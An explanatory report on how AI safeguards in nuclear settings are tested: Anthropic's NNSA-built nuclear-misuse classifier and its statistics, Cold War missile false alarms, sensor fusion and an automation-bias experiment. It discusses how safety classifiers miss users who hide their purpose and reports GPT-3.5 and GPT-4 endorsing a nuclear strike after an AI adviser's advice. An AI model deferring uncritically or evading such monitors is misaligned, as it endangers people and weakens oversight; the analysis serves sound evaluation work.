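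### How the agency and the company built it

In April 2024 NNSA staff began testing whether Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of tests, according to Anthropic, the agency gave the company a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it, and the company's staff used it to build a classifier that sorts conversations in real time, much as a spam filter sorts email.

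The agency had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share its best test material. Anthropic instead took example prompts from the agency and generated synthetic ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier, and the agency checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, harmful or benign. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

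This solved the secrecy problem but made the test less independent. The same agency supplied the indicators and example prompts and checked the results, so a high score mainly shows that the classifier agrees with the agency about prompts of that kind. If the indicators omit some kind of dangerous request, the test prompts probably omit it too. Repeating the cycle can also leak information about the test into the design, as with the nonproliferation detectors. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. Unless the final figures come from new prompts, they are probably too high.

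### What the test figures can support

Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but its percentages allow a rough calculation. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all the prompts, since overall accuracy was 96.2%. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful,

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

The rounded figures imply that a test of 300 prompts had about 219 harmful and 81 harmless ones. Because of rounding, the number of harmless prompts could be anywhere from 76 to 86, or a few more if the test had somewhat more than 300 prompts.

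The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts. By the formula used for Sizewell B, this result shows with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3.6%. The table applies several rates within that limit to a million conversations about nuclear subjects, assuming for illustration that 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would flag about 95 of those attempts in every row.

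| True false-alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms in 81 prompts | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 5% | about 36,000 | 1 in 381 |
| 1% | 44% | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 92% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 100 | 1 in 2 |

A classifier that sends its reviewers 10,000 false flags would have had a 44% chance of raising no false alarms in this test, matching the perfect score of one that sends them 100. To show that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. A language model can easily write that many, but people would still have to check that they were harmless and varied.

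The 3.6% figure is the highest plausible rate given the result, and the true rate may be much lower. The rate should be lower still across all of Claude's traffic, because most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear technology.

The evidence for the detection rate is better. The classifier missed 11 or 12 of 219 harmful prompts, so Anthropic can be 95% confident that it detects at least 91% of prompts like these. The accuracy figure is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the classifier's accuracy would have been 97.4%.

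Axios first reported the 5.2% error as harmless conversations labelled harmful, rather than harmful ones labelled harmless, and later corrected it. The difference is large when harmful conversations are rare. In the example above, missing 5.2% of the real attempts means five missed conversations, whereas flagging 5.2% of the harmless conversations would mean about 52,000 false flags.

### How a news event changed the traffic

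Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other protections. Real conversations were more complicated than the synthetic prompts. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

This is drift caused by a change in the inputs: users had begun to talk more about a subject on which the classifier made more mistakes. Suppose that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations about nuclear weapons in the news and 0.01% of other harmless nuclear conversations. If 2% of the harmless conversations are about the news, the overall false-alarm rate is

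0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.01% ≈ 0.03%

If a crisis raised that share to 40%, the overall rate would rise to about 0.4%, nearly 14 times as high. The reviewers' work would grow even more, because people would also have more conversations about nuclear weapons.

Developers can prepare for this by measuring the false-alarm rate separately for news, history, fiction, coursework and other harmless subjects. They can then estimate how a change in the mix would affect the overall rate. With only 81 harmless prompts, each subject would have only a handful, far too few for a useful estimate.

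Anthropic also tested the classifier's detection by accident when members of its red team, unaware that the classifier was running, tried deliberately worrying prompts during routine work. The classifier flagged them. This was a blind trial, like the one with planted sources at a port, but Anthropic did not say how many prompts the team tried, and an openly worrying prompt is easier to catch than one from somebody who hides their purpose.

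### Screening in two stages

Anthropic corrected the Middle East errors by adding a second step, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about warheads may look suspicious on its own, but hundreds of similar questions from the same week suggest that people are asking because of the news.

Let *d* be the first step's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. If the second step keeps a share *k* of the real attempts that reach it and a share *m* of the false alarms, then

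overall detection rate = *d* × *k*

overall false-alarm rate = *f* × *m*

Unlike the calculation for paired sensors, this one does not assume that the two steps err independently, because *k* and *m* refer only to conversations that the first step has already flagged. Developers therefore have to measure both on flagged conversations. A second step that does well on ordinary traffic may do badly on the difficult cases the first step sends it.

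The next table uses the same million conversations and assumes that the second step keeps 95% of the real attempts and 5% of the false alarms.

| First step | Flagged by the first step | Left after the second step | Share of remaining flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: detects 94.8%, false-alarm rate 0.1% | 95 real, 1,000 false | 90 real, 50 false | about 2 in 3 |
| Loose: detects 99%, false-alarm rate 1% | 99 real, 10,000 false | 94 real, 500 false | about 1 in 6 |

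With the strict setting, the second step examines only about 1,100 conversations out of a million, so it can be slower and more thorough than the first, but it cannot catch an attempt that the first step missed. A developer most worried about missed attempts can loosen the first step, as in the lower row, but staff would then have to investigate about 600 conversations instead of 140.

Because the second step reviews conversations in groups, it may clear a harmful one that arrives among hundreds of harmless questions about the news. Anthropic reported that this step cleared harmless conversations, but not how often it would clear harmful ones. Testers could find out by planting known harmful conversations among the flagged ones during a busy news week.

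### The missing figures

Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but its announcement gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate for that traffic. It also left out the number of flags, the share of conversations monitored and what staff do once the second step confirms a flag.

The detection rate would be hard to measure. In the example, the classifier misses about five real attempts per million conversations, so reviewers would have to read nearly 200,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one missed attempt. The share of flags that are false is much easier to measure, as it is at the border portals, and Anthropic could publish it without revealing what any user wrote.

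The classifier's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. If it monitors 10% of conversations, and real attempts are as common in those as in the rest, a detection rate of 94.8% would catch only 9.5% of all attempts. Axios reported that Anthropic had started with a limited amount of traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the coverage of other Anthropic filters.

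The synthetic test is also weak evidence about users who try to deceive the classifier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that American and British government testers found weaknesses in other Anthropic safeguard classifiers and that the company then fixed them. A comparable report on the nuclear classifier would have to state how many attempts the testers made and how much access they had, as a report on a plant's red team would.

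### Is knowledge the right thing to guard?

Some experts doubt that filtering conversations about weapons addresses the main danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, held workshops with nuclear security specialists in 2025. Its *Research Update* (2026) concludes that an attacker's biggest obstacle is getting nuclear material rather than knowledge. The specialists considered theft of material and sabotage of a facility the most serious risks in civilian nuclear security. AI might help with either by piecing together public information about a site or by producing messages that deceive its staff.

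Requests of this kind may not mention weapons, and many would look much the same if the target were a dam or a refinery. A classifier trained to recognise weapons development could miss most of them and still score 94.8% on its own test. The forum suggests it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites than on what AI models can do.

Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of AI companies' self-chosen risk limits, argue that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse. They also argue that attackers can bypass any guardrail that developers add to a generative model. They were writing about AI for nuclear licensing and weapons work, not about this classifier.

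Anthropic's arrangement with the agency partly addresses the point about expertise, because government specialists decided what was secret and gave the company only what it was allowed to hold. However, the classifier cannot use indicators that the agency considered too sensitive to share, and these may be among the most informative.

Anthropic uses the classifier as one of several tools, and someone who got past them all would still need nuclear material. The argument about bypassing guardrails is therefore not decisive, and a modest detection rate is acceptable as long as nobody guards the material less closely because chatbots now have a filter.

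### Adoption and later results

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. In January 2026 the Forum listed classifiers as one possible protection, alongside removing certain information from models, but did not report that any other developer had adopted Anthropic's. It saw substantial uncertainty about which further measures were needed and which industry should provide them. A company that adopted the classifier would need to run its own tests, because its users may ask about different subjects in different languages.

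Anthropic's later publications focus more on other weapons. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) assesses four categories of catastrophic risk, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons and none of which concerns nuclear weapons. Anthropic's (2026) summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 describe automated filters for chemical and biological weapons but do not mention a nuclear one.

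Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, also includes no nuclear cases among its seven areas of misuse. This is only weak evidence that nobody attempted nuclear misuse, because the company selected the most notable and novel cases and could not have included an attempt that the classifier missed.

The partnership is now in doubt. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Anthropic can run a classifier on its own traffic without the government, but if the NNSA withdrew, the company would lose the specialists who supplied the indicators and checked the labels. It would need their help again to retest the classifier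 after the model or users' questions changed.

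## Missile early warning: false alarms and human judgement

A false alarm about a missile attack is far more dangerous than one about a chatbot user, which takes a reviewer a few minutes to deal with. Military officers have only minutes to recognise the mistake, while bomber crews start their engines. This happened several times in 1979 and 1980. None of these incidents involved machine learning, but official investigators recorded the American ones in enough detail for us to ask how AI would have handled them.

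### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, analysed satellite and radar data at its headquarters in Colorado. It sent the results to three other command posts: one at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, and two that served the Pentagon.

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD had been testing software on the computers that also handled live warnings, and simulated attack data got into the live system. The false data flowed for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. By then at least ten fighters had been ordered into the air and the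 president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), based on declassified records, reports that NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure.

The next year's alarms had a different cause. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes them. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false warnings came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

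NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff had no display of the outgoing messages, so they didn't see the error.

There is less evidence about the Soviet alarm of September 1983, and most of it comes from later press accounts. A satellite registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches, according to UPI (2019). The system was new and showed only a handful of missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not pass it on, according to Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

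| Alarm | Cause | Class of error | Time until officers rejected it | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack entered the live system | Bad input | 6 to 8 minutes | Sensors had detected no missiles |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Chip changed zeros to 2s | Hardware fault | "Within minutes" | Sensors had detected no missiles; on 3 June the numbers also made no sense and differed between posts |
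| September 1983 | Satellite mistook sunlight for launches | Misread signal | No official figure | An officer doubted that a real attack would be so small |

American sensors have also produced false alarms. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The news woke William Odom, a White House military aide, who wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

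The date of one well-known incident is still uncertain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telephoning President Carter to report 2,200 incoming missiles when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979 in its 2012 account, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

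### How people filtered the alarms

These were the worst of many cases. Officers at the four command posts held a conference call whenever a detection needed evaluating. In the 18 months to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine calls, as well as 147 calls about possible threats to North America, which came roughly once every four days. Four incidents in that period led to a higher-level call with more senior officers, but none led to the highest-level call, which would have brought in the president.

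The people in this system therefore rejected all 147 possible threats before they reached the president. By the formula used for Sizewell B, that record gives 95% confidence only that they would wrongly pass on fewer than about 2% of such alarms. With about 98 alarms a year, a 2% error rate would send about two false alarms to the president annually. The true rate was probably far lower, but nobody could have shown that from these figures.

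Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had judged the data correctly. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two views are compatible. Although no one was about to launch a missile, people did take visible military steps in response to an error. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the emergency call had already started the procedure. Soviet officers could have seen such steps as preparations for an attack. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

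The senators also worried that if a real attack had followed a false alarm, officers might have dismissed it as more false data. Officers had been good at recognising false data, but there was some confusion afterwards while they looked for its source. An enemy able to cause false alarms could exploit this.

### Which of these errors AI would have caught

AI would probably have made the 1979 alarm worse. NORAD's test data were designed to look like an attack, and developers would have to train a warning model partly on similar data. Hruby and Miller (2021) point out in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that real data for nuclear uses are limited, and that failures of warning systems have provided very little. A model trained on simulated attacks might have immediately classified NORAD's test data as an attack, with high confidence.

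The satellites and radars had detected nothing. A model with its own connection to them could have flagged the mismatch, but so could a simple rule that rejects any warning without a matching sensor report. NORAD adopted an even simpler remedy, a separate test centre that cost $16 million. NORAD staff had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but had not received the money.

In June 1980, whether an AI caught the error would have depended on where it was used. The chip corrupted messages after NORAD had analysed the data, so a model doing that analysis would have been right, but the warnings would still have been false. A model at SAC might have noticed that missiles were appearing and vanishing without any pattern. Error-checking codes, which NORAD added afterwards, detect altered messages more reliably than a model would, and engineers can prove how well they work.

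*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests using AI to recognise warnings caused by faulty sensors. This would be useful, but it would not have helped in November 1979 or June 1980, when the sensors were working properly.

The 1983 alarm is the best case for AI. A classifier can compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones and take the sun's position into account. However, the Soviet system was new, so its developers may have had few or no examples of the reflection of sunlight that caused the alarm. Petrov had to judge the alarm before they could have added it to the training data.

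Petrov also relied on his own expectation, which wasn't in the satellite data, that the United States would start a war with a massive attack. That reasoning worked in 1983, but it would have made the false alarm of 1979 more believable, because the screens then showed the kind of massive attack that officers expected. Building his rule into a model would help it reject small false alarms but not large ones. An enemy who knew the rule could also begin a real attack with a small launch that the model would be likely to dismiss.

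### Why the warning must come from two kinds of sensor

The main technical safeguard against misread signals is "dual phenomenology", which means confirming an attack with two sensors that detect different physical effects. American satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars later detect the missile itself. In the United States, an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*.

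Sensors that rely on different physics are less likely to make the same error. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, but the moon does not register as a burning rocket motor on an infrared satellite. The sunlight that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983 would not have produced a radar track.

Checking a satellite warning against radar takes time. A land-based missile needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and radars detect it several minutes after satellites do. A missile from a nearby submarine arrives much sooner, so waiting for radar may use up a large part of the time available.

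Two kinds of sensor are also not enough if their data reach people by a single route. The 1979 and 1980 errors arose downstream of the sensors. SAC and the Pentagon could expose the 1980 error quickly because they could compare NORAD's data on submarine-launched missiles with data they received directly from the satellites and a radar. For most other radars, they received data only through NORAD.

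### How data fusion can remove the check

AI could combine, or "fuse", data from the sensors and give officers a single assessment. Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working if a sensor fails, and produce an answer sooner. But it can also remove the requirement that both sensors agree, and require only that their combined score be high enough.

Suppose the software expresses each sensor's evidence as a ratio: how many times more likely the reading would be during an attack than in peacetime. If the sensors err independently, then

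combined ratio = satellite ratio × radar ratio

The satellite detects what looks very much like a launch, with a ratio of 100,000. The radar detects nothing, but it may be too early for the radar to see a missile, so this is only moderate evidence against an attack, with a ratio of 1/20. The combined ratio is 5,000. If the alarm setting is 1,000, the software reports an attack even though only one sensor has detected anything. A strict two-sensor rule would not yet confirm an attack.

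The software's arithmetic is correct. The danger is that the figure of 100,000 comes from a model that may never have seen sunlight reflect off clouds at that angle. A two-sensor rule protects against a badly wrong estimate because no amount of confidence in one sensor can make up for the lack of confirmation from the other. (Since attacks are so rare, even a ratio of 5,000 that was right would not make an attack likely.)

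Fusion can also make the sensors less independent. The software might use the satellite's detection to point the radar and lower its alarm threshold in that part of the sky. If that raised the radar's false-alarm rate there from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the radar would falsely confirm satellite errors 100 times as often.

Officers would also lose clues that an alarm is false. In June 1980 they recognised a false alarm partly because SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different numbers. If every post had received the same fused assessment, all of the posts would have shown the same error, as their screens did in 1979.

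Designers could keep the check by giving each type of sensor its own model and its own route to the officers, and by showing the fused result beside the separate ones. Officers would still see a strong satellite warning, but they would also see that the radar had not confirmed it. Hart and Goldwater similarly recommended that the people who decide whether an attack is under way should not also decide how to respond. An AI that both assessed the threat and recommended a strike would combine the two jobs.

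### China's early-warning posture

China has built large radars and infrared satellites that would allow it to detect incoming missiles and strike back before they land, according to a Pentagon report of December 2025. It therefore has the equipment to confirm an attack with two types of sensor. Richter and Tom argue in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China probably does not require such confirmation.

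Richter and Tom base this on Chinese military writing. Researchers linked to the armed forces have published several methods for recognising ballistic missiles by fusing data from different sensors, and some of these methods use AI. Other researchers look for technical ways to suppress false alarms from infrared satellites. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural safeguards, which could slow the response. An earlier analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts.

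Some Chinese experts have publicly warned about false alarms. In a 2021 article in the armed forces' newspaper, one of them cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate it.

Richter and Tom's conclusion about two-sensor confirmation is plausible but weakly supported. Engineers publish papers on sensor fusion because it is a technical problem, while a rule about when to believe a warning would normally be secret. Saltini and colleagues also expect the United States to use AI to fuse sensor data, even though it has a two-sensor rule. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot assess China's rules with high confidence. They would change their view if they saw evidence that fused results only played a supporting role, that separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were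 discussing false alarms more often.

The uncertainty itself matters to other countries. If American planners believe China might act on a single fused warning, they must consider how their own missile tests, exercises and alerts would look to software they know nothing about.

### What is publicly known about AI in NC3

Public sources describe plenty of automation in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but little machine learning. According to Saltini and colleagues, existing software combines sensor data to characterise threats, tracks the readiness of nuclear forces, presents options to commanders and prepares coded orders once a person has decided. People interpret the warnings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that "simpler forms of AI" are already in use in areas including early-warning sensors,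 without saying which.

Agahi describes two projects that would go further. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to weed out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Public accounts give no false-alarm or detection rate for either project.

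Statements of intent are harder to interpret. In 2025, US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, called AI "central" to modernising NC3. Yet in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He also quotes Strategic Command's promise to use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", so he seems to define direct integration narrowly.

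Scharre and Depp judged in War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was not a current priority at the Pentagon. Work on NC3 cybersecurity continues, but the department is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

The claim that advanced AI is already entering nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is speculation. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely, but they acknowledge that they had to infer much of their account because the details are classified. They rely partly on the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic work with American nuclear weapons laboratories. That work concerns research and the risks of the companies' own models, and it isn't evidence that any model has been connected to a missile-warning system.

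AI errors may reach nuclear decisions sooner by an indirect route. Shanahan thinks armed forces will almost certainly use AI in neighbouring systems, such as those for intelligence and surveillance. A model's mistaken report that an enemy is moving its missiles could then reach a president through several human briefings, by which time nobody in the room might know that AI had produced it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

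### An experiment with an AI adviser

After the 1980 alarms, the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that another malfunction might cause a false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. AI could weaken these safeguards through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much.

An undergraduate thesis tested this in a survey experiment with 113 people. Participants read five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had really done.

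One group had no AI. Another received assessments they believed came from a specially trained AI, and its advice was reasonable in the first four crises. The last group had the same adviser, except that it made one obvious mistake during those crises. The experimenter had written the AI's advice for both groups. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a nuclear strike.

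| Group | Chose to strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

Participants advised by the reliable AI were more than three times as likely to strike as those without AI, and its advice also raised their own estimates of the danger. Seeing the AI make one earlier mistake removed the effect.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The percentages are consistent with groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, of whom 3, 11 and 4 chose to strike. With groups this small, the true difference between the first two could be from about 5 to 41 percentage points. About two thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and a survey cannot reproduce the fear of a real crisis. All the results on bias come from a single scenario.

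The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so people may defer to any adviser, human or AI, that has been right four times. That would change how the bias should be described, but would not make it less worrying. Real officers might be more careful because the stakes are so high, or less careful because they are tired, rushed and used to months of good advice from the system.

The thesis also tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the task, with ten runs in each condition. Without the AI's advice, neither model struck in the fifth crisis. With advice from a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 struck in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. Current models may behave differently, but a designer who wants one model to check another should test whether the checking model also defers to the other's advice.

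### Testing people and machines together

The experiment suggests that officers may have judged the alarms of 1979 and 1980 correctly because they were used to false ones, like the participants who had seen the AI fail. Officers at the command posts dealt with a possible threat every four days, and every one turned out to be harmless. If AI removes most false alarms, as its developers hope, officers will get less practice in doubting the system and have more reason to trust it.

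Separate tests of the software and the officers would miss this effect. If a system raises *n* false alarms a year and officers wrongly accept a share *a* of them, then

false alarms accepted per year = *n* × *a*

Suppose an old system raises 90 false alarms a year and officers accept 1% of them, or 0.9 a year. A new AI raises only 30. If greater trust makes officers 3.6 times as likely to accept each one, as in the experiment, they will accept 1.08 a year. The warning system as a whole will then be worse, even though the software raises two thirds fewer false alarms.

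A useful test would therefore have real crews use the real displays, with realistic time limits and at the end of a long shift. The AI's output should contain planted errors, including both false alarms and missed attacks. The thesis tested only a case in which ignoring the AI was right. Participants who had seen it fail may have become better judges of its output, or they may have started ignoring it whether or not it was right, which would be dangerous if the next warning were real.

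If crews rejected all of about 300 planted false alarms, then by the Sizewell B formula we could be 95% confident that they accept fewer than 1%. If each alarm took eight minutes, as the 1979 one did, the trials would take 40 hours, spread over many crews. Testers should compare crews with and without the AI, and repeat the trials after crews have worked with it for several months, because trust takes time to develop.

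The 1979 alarm also shows why such tests must run on a separate copy of the warning system, so that planted errors can never reach the live one. Crews would then know they were in an exercise and be calmer than in a real emergency, so the results would probably be a best case.

### Who would do the testing, and who could check it?

Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, five American defence and nuclear bodies, including Strategic Command and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would write a common framework for assessing AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and in the care of the nuclear stockpile. The framework would include measuring how often a model invents information, observing operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks to see how the AI and its operators respond.

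Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would carry out the assessments. They would have the necessary access to classified data and working crews, which outsiders lack. But Strategic Command would also use the systems, and both belong to the department that buys them. The proposal does not provide for an independent team like the one that examines reactor software in Britain. It also sets no numerical limit, so the assessors would have to decide for themselves whether a result was good enough. The proposal would also add the AI office and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to the council that oversees nuclear weapons programmes, which would bring in expertise but not independence.

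The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, puts more emphasis on independent review. In September 2026 its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on all nuclear-armed countries to hold fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are comprehensive, independent and regular examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, through misjudgement or without authority. The organisation argues that a promise of human control means little if leaders depend on AI assessments or have no time to question them. It also doubts earlier reviews' assumption that experts can adequately test the technology.

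"Independent" could mean a separate office in the same department, a panel of retired officials with security clearances, or investigators who answer to a legislature. Only the investigators would be outside the department under review. Besides documents, reviewers would need the data behind the models, a working copy to attack, and permission to plant errors in exercises. The two proposals could be combined, with the Pentagon running the trials and independent reviewers choosing some of the planted errors and checking the results.

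Secrecy makes public scrutiny difficult, and officials have used it to hide embarrassing facts. After the 1979 alarm, sources told The New York Times that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. Another false alert, on 28 May 1980, stayed out of the public record until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012.

Some outside checking still took place despite the secrecy. Senator Hart visited NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre, Senate staff went to SAC, and the two senators wrote a classified report and a public one. GAO, which works for Congress, examined NORAD's records separately and rejected the senators' suggestion that purchasing rules were part of the problem. Both investigations followed newspaper reports of the alarms, but a fail-safe review would have to take place before anything went wrong.

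Some results would have to stay secret, because an enemy could exploit a published list of the attacks a system tends to miss. Counts of false alarms are less sensitive. The Senate published 18 months of them in 1980, and a government could publish the same counts for an AI warning system, along with the share of planted false alarms that its crews believed.

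## From a tolerable accident rate to a test requirement

Neither proposal for reviewing AI in missile warning specifies how small the risk of an accident must be. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that states agree on a cap for the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear launch, for example one in ten million. Engineers could then work back from the cap to the false-alarm rate allowed for an AI component, and from that rate to a test. The same method works for less dangerous equipment, such as a plant monitor.

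### The reactor benchmark behind the proposal

Saltini and Pan think China and the United States need to do more than promise that humans will control nuclear weapons. A person can believe a false warning, and no country can easily check how another uses AI. They prefer what regulators call a performance-based rule, which sets a result and lets designers choose how to achieve it. The NRC gives the example of a skydiving rule that requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but lets the jumper either pull a cord or rely on a device that opens it automatically.

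Their proposed cap on launches is modelled on a benchmark that the NRC set out in 1986, under which a reactor should have less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of operation. For the 94 American reactors together, the limit is about one release in 10,600 years. The cap on launches is about 940 times stricter for a country as a whole. Even so, if nine nuclear-armed states each only just met it, the chance of an accidental launch somewhere in the world would be about one in 11,000 over a century.

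The reactor benchmark was hard to use because the policy did not define a "large release". NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* says the agency's staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the benchmark far stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve, and the commissioners let them stop looking. The staff instead used limits of one core damage event in 10,000 reactor-years and a one in ten chance that the containment then fails. Together these allow a release once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the 1986 benchmark allowed.

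Nuclear weapons already have numerical safety limits, but for a different kind of accident. The U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023) amends a manual that limits the chance of a missile's motor igniting by accident to one in ten million over the missile's lifetime. For a fault that launches a ground-based missile through its normal firing sequence, the limit is one in a trillion. Both limits were already in the Air Force's *Design, Evaluation, Troubleshooting, and Maintenance Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994). For an assumed force of 400 missiles that each serve for 30 years, they allow one accidental ignition in 750,000 years and one accidental launch through the firing sequence in 75 billion years.

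These limits apply to faults in the equipment. The manual sets no numerical limit for authorisation, the step that releases a weapon for use, so it does not cover the risk that leaders give a valid order because of a false warning. Saltini and Pan's cap would cover that risk.

### Working through an event tree

Saltini and Pan would use event trees to find out whether a command system meets the cap. Reactor engineers have relied on this method since the 1970s. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and follows each safeguard that might stop it from causing an accident. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) already describes a similar analysis of how a weapon might launch unintentionally, though it says the analysis "may or may not be quantitative".

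In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system invents threat data. Back-up systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, officers may notice the error when they check the report against the original sensor readings. If the officers also miss it, the data go to the people who draw up strike recommendations.

Saltini and Pan give no probabilities, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the AI produces one false threat report a year, and that three safeguards (the back-up systems, the officers and the leaders who receive the recommendation) each fail once in a hundred times. If they fail independently, the yearly probability of an accidental launch is

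1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

This is one in a million, ten times the limit. Analysts would repeat the calculation for every other starting event, such as a faulty chip or a faked signal, and add up the results. If the total were above the limit, the state would have to remove AI from the riskiest roles or improve the safeguards. A fourth safeguard as good as the others would bring this example down to one in 100 million.

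That is true only if the safeguards fail independently. The table assumes that some fraction of each safeguard's failures has a cause that also disables all the other safeguards.

| Safeguards | Yearly probability of an accidental launch | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| Four, independent | 1 in 100,000,000 | one tenth |
| Three, 0.1% of failures shared | about 1 in 91,000 | 110 times |
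| Three, 1% of failures shared | about 1 in 9,900 | 1,010 times |
| Four, 1% of failures shared | about 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times |

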